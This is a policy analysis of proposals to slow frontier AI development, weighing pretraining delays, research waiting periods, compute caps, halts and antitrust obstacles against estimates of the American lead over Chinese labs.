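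Some recent evidence suggests that Chinese labs depend on their rivals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu's next large model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. Both reports come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's problem is a shortage of chips, which an American slowdown would not make worse.

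Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to American models' outputs mainly hurts the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates labs release between major models. Losing chips hurts the huge pretraining runs behind the major models. A pause in American releases would probably slow Chinese updates first.

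A delay can affect a company's lead and its country's lead very differently. Anthropic might lose nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company by delaying six weeks. If OpenAI is about as advanced and keeps going, the United States loses little or nothing to China. A law that imposed the same delay on every American company would leave their positions relative to each other roughly unchanged but shorten the national lead by about the length of the delay.

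### Speed limits on research

The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The rest of the company's research continues during the postponement. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Qian, also projects that pretraining will use only 7% of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026. But later stages of training need a pretrained model, so a delay in pretraining can still hold up work on the other chips.

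If the estimate of two to three days is right, the postponement barely reduces the American lead, but it also gives safety researchers little extra time before dangerous AI arrives. Any benefit must come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws.

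A waiting period on using new models for research has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Safety researchers can use the model during that time, which gives them a short head start. Amodei suggested that a law set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it.

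Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

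In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the government restricts what companies may put into AI development, for instance by capping the compute they spend on research. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its lead. If American labs gave up half of their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, a loss of one doubling, or 3.25 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

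Strict enough safety measures could use up the whole lead. By the same arithmetic, giving up three-quarters of the compute would shorten the lead by six and a half months, which is about its measured size. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs would have less left to copy as they neared the frontier.

Amodei suggested a compute cap in September, but by November he preferred to block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Lifland's group prefers caps for now. A cap is easier to define, whereas someone has to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and Lifland expects disputes over those judgments because the science is immature. But a cap slows a careful company as much as a careless one.

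The next table compares the main measures. The last column assumes that every leading American company follows the rule and that Chinese labs are not slowed at all, so most of the figures are upper limits.

| Measure | American progress lost | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, tests and audits (Alexander's 1–2%) | 1–3 days | about 1% |
| Longer tests before release | None, but later sales | 0% |
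| Six-week pretraining delay (AI Futures Project) | 2–3 days | about 1% |
| 14-day wait before use in research | 2–4 weeks | 7–13% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2–5 months | 29–71% |
| Giving up half of all compute | 3.25 months | 46% |
| Full halt | As long as it lasts | 100% after seven months |

The 60- to 90-day wait is the first measure in the table that would use up a substantial part of the lead. The United States would still be ahead after the wait if its lead is seven months, but it might not be if its lead is only three or four.

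### Stopping altogether

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said one priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to what Amodei wants his speed limit to prevent.

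An American law halting AI development would not stop Chinese labs. If they kept going at full speed, they would catch up with the American labs in about seven months. If they slowed down because they had no new American models to learn from, catching up might take up to 13 months, which is how far behind their own resources should leave them. Once they caught up, they would have to advance on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and he particularly doubts that China would then push the frontier much further.

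American companies would also still have their chips after a halt. If leads in AI are always catchable, a country with several times its rival's compute could restart and probably regain the lead, though it would lose some time and business. But if the first country to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, falling behind at the wrong moment could be permanent. A halt therefore looks far riskier to someone who believes a lead can become uncatchable than to someone who doesn't.

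Most people who want a halt want other countries to stop too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a pause in June, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Lifland would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing.

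### The antitrust obstacle

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A joint slowdown would remove that pressure, but it could be illegal.

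The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. Holland & Knight warns that regulators or customers could treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Two companies may each decide independently to hold a model back for three months, but if they agree to do it together, a court might see them as two factories agreeing to produce less. The law thus leaves companies free to slow down separately, which sets each of them back the most. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, gives companies that coordinate only partial protection.

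Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss joint limits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of his plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

The competitors agreed so quickly that some people became suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks. The American Conservative predicts that pacing will produce a cartel, because only rich, established companies could meet the new requirements. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister.

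The worry about newcomers is weaker for rules that apply only to the biggest developers. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and New York's requirements apply to large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A startup would face the full cost only once it had become a serious competitor. But a waiting period or a capability limit could protect the leaders from a fast-growing rival, because the rival would have to stop at the same point even if it had found a better method.

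A law avoids much of the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. It also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards carries more antitrust risk because it gives the government no role in setting them.

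### Too much and too little

Some critics think the United States has no time to spare. Zuhair's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months* reports Sacks's warning that excessive regulation could hand China the lead, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown outright. If the lead were really three months, a 60- to 90-day wait might use it up.

Even if the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything, not every delay is dangerous, because arriving first matters more than the margin. A country seven months ahead would still arrive first after losing one month. Losing two weeks would change the order only if the lead were under two weeks, and no estimate since 2023 has come close to that. The margin does matter if the winner needs the whole interval to build weapons or stop its rivals, as Aschenbrenner's argument suggests. Even then, a few days for reports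 and audits are trivial compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the lead, which differ by months.

Other critics think the companies are offering almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the wait gains 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he thinks six may be a gross overestimate.

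The 84 days are three times the four weeks in Lifland's model because Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that research stops completely during each wait. On either figure, 14 days is far too little if making superintelligence safe takes a long time. Lifland expects it to take many years, even with AI helping with the research. If he is right, the United States could not be cautious enough even by using up its entire lead, and an agreement with China becomes necessary.

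Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended a unilateral stop meant to raise awareness. Alexander, who thinks ordinary safety rules would barely reduce a lead, has argued against one. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped, its closest rival would soon catch up. The time directly gained would be short, and not obviously better than 84 days. The case for stopping alone depends on whether the shock would persuade other companies or governments to stop too.
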